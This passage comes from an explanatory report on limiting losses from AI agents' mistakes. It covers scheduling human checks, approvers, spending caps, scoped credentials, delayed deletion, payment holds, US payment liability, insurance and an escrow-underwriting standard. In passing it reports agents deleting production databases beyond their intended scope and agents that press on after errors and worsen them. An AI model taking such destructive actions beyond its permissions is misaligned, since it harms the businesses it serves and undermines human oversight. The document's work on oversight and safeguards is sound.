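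On long tasks, a check partway through can save work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, most of them looked through the steps from the beginning, corrected the error and had the agent redo everything after it. Frequent checks take time but leave less to redo, so Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, these scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

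The model minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo a step, but the payment agent can't reverse a transfer by repeating it. When an irreversible step needs approval, the approval has to come before the step, regardless of where the schedule would put the check.

### A second approver

Two reviewers who each independently catch half the errors would together catch three quarters. The second reviewer costs another $3 and raises the share of errors caught by 25 percentage points, which is worthwhile for the payment agent's calls above about $79,000.

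The benefit depends heavily on how independently the second person checks. If the second person catches only 5% of what the first one missed, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the classifier's misses, the break-even payment rises to about $800,000. Three people approved Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders, and all three shared the same misunderstanding. A second approver is therefore more useful when checking different evidence from the first. For example, one clerk could compare the payment with the invoice while another confirms the account by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

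A second approver can also make the first less careful, since each may rely on the other to catch errors. A company can test for this by planting errors before and after it adds the second approver and comparing the share of them the first approver catches.

### One reviewer for several agents

Reviewers have limited time, so even a worthwhile review may have to wait. At four and a half minutes each, reviewing all the payment agent's payments would take 750 hours a month. If the company has only 40 hours, it can review about 530 payments, and it should pick those with the largest *pqL* per minute of review. The last review it can fit in then costs more than $3, because it takes time from another review.

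When several agents wait for one person, the order in which the person answers them matters too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack a piece of information. An agent can search the records for the information, ask the person, or do other work while it waits. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. The model adds up the costs of delay, searching, interruption and answering.

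Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on one task alone always gives the best order for answering questions. In their example, task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Task B is less urgent, but a search has only a 10% chance. With just these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first and let A search, because A's search will probably find the answer and leave the person free for the third task.

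They also show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, since it can work while it waits. How rarely an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time. An agent should also be able to withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. For example, the payment agent could queue a question about a supplier's account, check earlier invoices while it waits, and cancel the question if the invoices answer it.

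Their practical method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and uses those estimates to choose the next step. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. The model includes the cost of waiting for a busy reviewer, but it assumes every human answer is correct, so it leaves out the chance that a busy reviewer approves something wrong.

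### Reviews that the law requires

Some decisions need human involvement regardless of the cost estimates. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online loan application. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and those to which the person has explicitly consented, but in both cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

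Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a quick click may not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company whose reviewers approve nearly everything an agent recommends could therefore catch few of the agent's errors and also have a legal problem.

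The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Once these duties start to apply, providers will have to design such systems so that people can override or stop them and stay aware of their tendency to trust the output too much. Companies that use the systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act will require two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

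These rules would rarely apply to the payment agent, because most of its suppliers are companies, or to the database agent's routine deletions. They might apply to an agent that closed customers' accounts or turned down their refunds. Where a legal duty applies, the team can no longer use the break-even amount to decide whether a person reviews the call, but it can still use *pqL* to decide how much time that person should get.

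## Lowering the loss with limits, undo and insurance

Blocking and approval stop some erroneous calls before they run. A company can also reduce the loss from the remaining errors by limiting what one call can reach, making actions easier to reverse, or delaying them until someone has had time to check. A smaller loss per error also changes the blocking threshold and the case for human approval. Contracts and insurance don't reduce the total loss, but they may shift part of it to someone else.

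### Spending caps and narrow credentials

By the earlier formula, a wrong payment of $200,000 costs the hypothetical payment agent's company $60,300 on average. If the payment system blocks any payment by the agent above $10,000, the agent's largest possible error costs $3,300 on average.

The cap reduces the average yearly loss much less. If a wrong $200,000 payment would otherwise happen once in 20 years, the cap saves about $3,000 a year. If 100 payments a month exceed the cap and each takes $3 of a clerk's time, the cap costs $3,600 a year. Spending about $600 a year more than the average saving may still be sensible, because it avoids a rare loss of $60,300.

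As with approval, a second limit should cover the total paid to each supplier. Mastercard offers companies software that enforces spending limits and authorisation rules for agents. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), guidance from the law firm Goodwin, suggests also restricting the type of transaction, the merchants and the timing.

Credentials also limit what an agent can reach. Railway offers access tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment, such as the test copy. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made the narrower choice obvious. Railway also lets agents connect through a server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it "not possible for an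 agent to go rogue" is too strong.

The invented database agent has excessive permissions one time in twenty. If tokens with narrower permissions reduced that to one in a hundred, bad deletions would fall from 0.2 to 0.04 a year. Each deletion would still cost $89,000, so the yearly loss would fall from $17,800 to $3,560.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

PocketOS's agent deleted the storage volume through Railway's API, the interface for programs. Deletions through the API took effect at once, while a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions, and it now delays deleting the backups too.

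In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer also reports losing a volume, on 13 April 2026, eleven days earlier than PocketOS. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. A team should therefore test whether it can undo actions taken through the same route its agent uses.

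Railway can also hold changes until a user has reviewed them. In May 2026 the user danniel-porto reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's agent had erased a live database with no backup. Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed both the removal and the replacement as discarded, so neither had taken effect.

Deletions can be undone only for a limited time. If an agent deletes a table on Friday evening, a 48-hour undo window closes on Sunday evening, possibly before anyone returns to work. Backups last longer, but the older ones are spaced further apart. According to Railway's *Backups* documentation, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If someone notices missing records after ten days, the newest usable backup may be up to a week older than the error, and after three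 months there may be no usable backup at all.

The agent's login should not be able to shorten the delay or delete the backups. Otherwise one wrong call, or a second call meant to complete the first, can remove both the data and the means of recovering it.

### How undo changes the approval rule

Suppose the database agent's company adds delayed deletion. Recovering from a wrong deletion now takes two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour and one hour of outage at $2,000, so the loss falls from $89,000 to $2,200.

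Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 of the agent's deletion calls would wrongly remove the live database, a review costs $10 and the reviewer catches half the errors. The average saving from a review is the probability of error multiplied by the catch rate and the loss:

Before: 0.001 × 0.5 × $89,000 = $44.50

After: 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,200 = $1.10

The review now costs nine times what it saves, although it used to save more than four times its cost. The company should stop asking for it, provided the undo works. The table's last column assumes that the undo fails one time in twenty and that the company then bears the same loss as before. All the figures are invented.

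| | No undo | Undo always works | Undo fails 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per wrong deletion | $89,000 | $2,200 | $6,540 |
| Yearly loss | $17,800 | $440 | $1,308 |
| Saving from one review | $44.50 | $1.10 | $3.27 |
| Blocking threshold | 0.056% | 2.2% | 0.76% |

Even with these failures, the $10 review isn't worthwhile. It would pay for itself again only if the undo failed more than about one time in five. Whether the ban on deleting the live database is worthwhile depends on how reliable the undo is. The ban costs $600 a year in blocked correct calls. It prevents only $440 of losses if the undo always works, but $1,308 if the undo fails one time in twenty.

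The team can check how often restorations fail by running tests. By the rule of three, it would need 60 successful test restorations in a row to rule out a failure rate above one in twenty with about 95% confidence.

### Holding a payment before release

A hold gives the company time to find an error while the money is still in its account. Suppose the payment agent's company holds every payment for a day, and a program that compares payments with invoices finds 60% of the errors in that time. Cancelling a held payment costs $20 of staff time. The average loss per error falls from $900 to

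0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $900 = $372

The hold saves money only if someone checks the held payments. At 60 errors a year, it then saves about $31,700. If it also makes one payment in 1,000 late, with a $100 fee for each, the fees come to $12,000 a year and the company still gains almost $20,000. The company could avoid most of those fees by giving the agent its invoices a day earlier.

### Where undo fails

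A backup doesn't help if the database agent emails customers' records to a stranger. The company can ask the recipient to delete the message but can't confirm that they did. It can lower this loss only before the message goes out, by limiting who the agent can email and how many records a message can contain, or by holding the message for a few minutes so that someone can cancel it.

A settled payment is similar, since the company then depends on the recipient or a court to get its money back. The 70% recovery rate in the payment example reflects suppliers' willingness to return money. It would be much lower if an attacker had chosen the account.

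Undoing a deletion may also leave some of its consequences in place. Restoring a database doesn't bring back a customer who went to a competitor during the outage. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse while trying to fix it, so an engineer should cut off the agent's access before starting the recovery.

A team that no longer needs to review recoverable deletions can use that time to review actions that can't be undone. For example, an agent can draft an email freely and need approval only to send it.

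### Who bears a wrong payment under US law

For payments, the law assigns the remaining loss according to who is paying and how. The table follows Goodwin's reading of US law.

| Payment | Main rule | Who usually bears an agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| A company's bank transfer | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The company |
| A consumer's debit or bank transfer | Regulation E | The consumer |
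| A consumer's credit card purchase | Regulation Z | The merchant, if the consumer can dispute the goods |

Under Article 4A, if a company and its bank agree on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. The invented payment agent uses its company's login and would pass such a procedure, so the company couldn't expect its bank to cover the $900.

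Consumers appear better protected. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that US law typically limits their losses from unauthorised transactions to $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit payments if they notify the bank in time. But Goodwin argues that a consumer who gives an agent the credentials for a bank account has authorised its payments, even those the consumer never intended. Consumers can also dispute credit card charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss.

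Goodwin calls the legal position between users and their banks "largely settled". The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) disagrees and says it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents' payments. Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, found no guidance on agents from the US consumer finance regulator as of November 2026, and notes that Regulation E doesn't state whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds. Goodwin's reading is plausible, but a company that sells to consumers shouldn't treat it as certain.

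Whether the user or the agent's provider bears the loss is even less clear. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight within the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The outcome would depend on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Some officials and companies want a simpler rule. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, reports a similar proposal in India from Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's technology chief. He would hold the regulated company behind the agent responsible if the agent ignored clear instructions, and the customer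 responsible if the instructions lacked safeguards.

### What the card networks add

Card networks can set terms for agents without waiting for new laws. Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Goodwin warns that a compliant provider may avoid Visa's penalties but can still face a claim from the user.

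Good records make it easier to tell whether an agent made an error. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes a Google protocol that uses cryptographic signatures to tie a purchase to the limits the consumer set. If an attacker changes the agent's instructions on the way to the merchant, the purchase no longer matches what the consumer signed.

American Express plans to pay for some agent errors itself. The terms in its *The next generation of commerce* cover purchases that registered agents make on its US credit cards, if the purchase departs from the cardholder's confirmed instructions and the agent had sent those instructions to American Express. The cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. The protection would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges, but perhaps not if the instructions were subjective, such as "best" or "really nice".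 It would not reimburse the payment agent's company for a mistaken bank transfer.

These promises have had little testing. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that agents still make few consumer card purchases and that JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents whose users give them card details. For payments between companies, PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* treats who pays for an authorised agent's mistake as unsettled.

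### Limits on a vendor's liability

A company may be able to recover part of a loss from the agent's vendor, but the contract can severely limit the amount. Suppose the company using the database agent pays its vendor $12,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees and excludes lost revenue. Of the $89,000 deletion loss, $60,000 is lost revenue. The company could claim at most $12,000 of the remaining $29,000, so it would bear at least $77,000 of the loss even if the vendor accepted all the blame.

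The company would also have to prove what happened. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* advises companies to check which party is responsible when an agent acts outside its instructions, and whether the contract gives them access to the agent's logs. Goodwin expects large merchants to be able to use contracts to shift the risk of disputed purchases to the agent's platform, while smaller ones may have to accept it. A severity estimate should deduct a vendor's payment only if the contract supports it, and should multiply that payment by the chance of collecting it.

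### Insurance for AI errors in 2026

Insurers used to cover many AI losses without mentioning AI. For example, according to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could pay for data breaches involving AI, and technology errors-and-omissions policies could cover a software supplier's liability for failures. Insurers are now stating whether they cover AI, and they exclude it more often than they include it.

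In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Carrier Management (2026). The exclusions are optional (Jones Day, *AEye on Coverage*, 2026), so policies will differ. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that insurers are increasingly filing with state regulators to use them.

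These exclusions matter little for the two invented agents, because general liability insurance covers claims by other people and most of these agents' losses are the company's own. They would matter more for an agent that published a false accusation about a customer.

Jones Day suggests that cyber or property insurance may cover interruptions caused by AI failures, which could include an outage after a mistaken deletion. The company should check whether its policy requires an attack or physical damage, because a mistaken deletion involves neither.

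The size of the loss also affects whether insurance is useful. Suppose a policy covers deletions with a $25,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the company pays itself. The insurer would pay $64,000 for an average $89,000 deletion, or $12,800 a year at 0.2 deletions a year, and would charge more than that to cover its own costs. With delayed deletion, the usual loss is $2,200, which is below the deductible, so the policy would pay only when the undo fails. A policy with the same deductible would pay nothing towards the payment agent's $54,000 yearly loss, because its errors cost $900 each.

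### The Agentic Risk Standard

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose arranging compensation for each job before an agent starts it. Their Agentic Risk Standard sets rules for holding and releasing money when a user hires another party's agent. Two of the researchers work at t54, which publishes the standard's software.

If the agent is making a slide deck, the user risks only the fee. The user pays the fee into escrow, an account that holds it until an evaluator has checked the work against a signed agreement. The fee then goes to the agent's provider or back to the user.

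Holding the fee isn't enough when the agent needs the user's money to do the job, as in a currency exchange. That money has to leave before anyone can check the result, so the standard adds an underwriter, who accepts the risk of failure for a price:

1. The underwriter estimates the chance of failure, quotes a premium and may require the provider to deposit collateral.
2. If the user pays the premium and the provider deposits the collateral, the job can go ahead once the required parties approve the release of the money. If either refuses, the user must accept the whole risk in writing or the job ends.
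3. The agent does the job and submits evidence, such as a bank receipt.
4. The evaluator checks the evidence. After a success, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. After a covered failure, the collateral goes towards the user's loss and the underwriter pays the rest, up to a limit.

In the paper's example, a user exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The provider charges a $2 fee and deposits $1, and the underwriter charges 20 cents.

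The simulated underwriter sets its premium with this formula:

premium = *p̂* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

Here *p̂* is the estimated probability of failure, *M* is the money at risk and *D* is the collateral. The loading, *λ*, covers the underwriter's costs and profit. For a $2,000 payment with a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure, no collateral and no loading, the premium is $1. This exceeds the payment agent's expected loss of 45 cents because the formula assumes that the whole $2,000 is lost in a failure.

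When failures are rare, a small error in estimating how often they happen can greatly change the premium. If the underwriter wrongly counts 1% of sound payments as failures, its estimated failure rate rises from 0.05% to about 1.05%, and the $1 premium becomes $21.

Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. Users bought cover if they thought their expected loss was higher than the premium, and providers were less willing to deposit collateral when the underwriter asked for more. With a perfect risk estimate and no loading, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. At a loading of 1.0, which doubles the premium, users covered only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter stayed solvent at every tested loading of 0.1 or more.

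The 61% overstates the benefit because the simulation doesn't count premiums among users' losses. Without a loading for expenses and profit, premiums should roughly equal the underwriter's payouts on average, so users mostly exchange an uncertain loss for a certain cost. Hua and colleagues also did not calibrate the simulation to real failure rates. Its jobs fail 15% of the time on average, which is 300 times the payment agent's failure rate.

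The simulation is more useful for showing what happens when the underwriter misjudges risk. When the underwriter missed every real risk and raised no false alarms, its premiums fell to zero, users insured 82% of jobs and its final balance was −67,483. Users' losses fell by as much as 91% when the underwriter underestimated risk this badly, but only because the simulation let it keep paying claims after its money had run out.

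Hua and colleagues also claim that collateral stops some bad jobs from going ahead, but their figures conflict. For the same test, they report a maximum reduction in failures of about 19% in one place and 40% to 42% in another.

They conclude that the main difficulty is estimating risk, since the rules for moving money are comparatively easy to write. Overestimating the risk makes reliable providers deposit unnecessary collateral, and underestimating it bankrupts the underwriter. Failure rates also vary with the task, the tools and the users, and some harms, such as a loss of privacy, have no agreed price. The payment agent's log of 20,000 checked payments would give an underwriter a starting point, although with a 95% range of 5 to 18 errors, premiums could differ more than threefold. For the database agent, the underwriter would have little evidence beyond the engineers' guess about how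 often the agent has excessive permissions.
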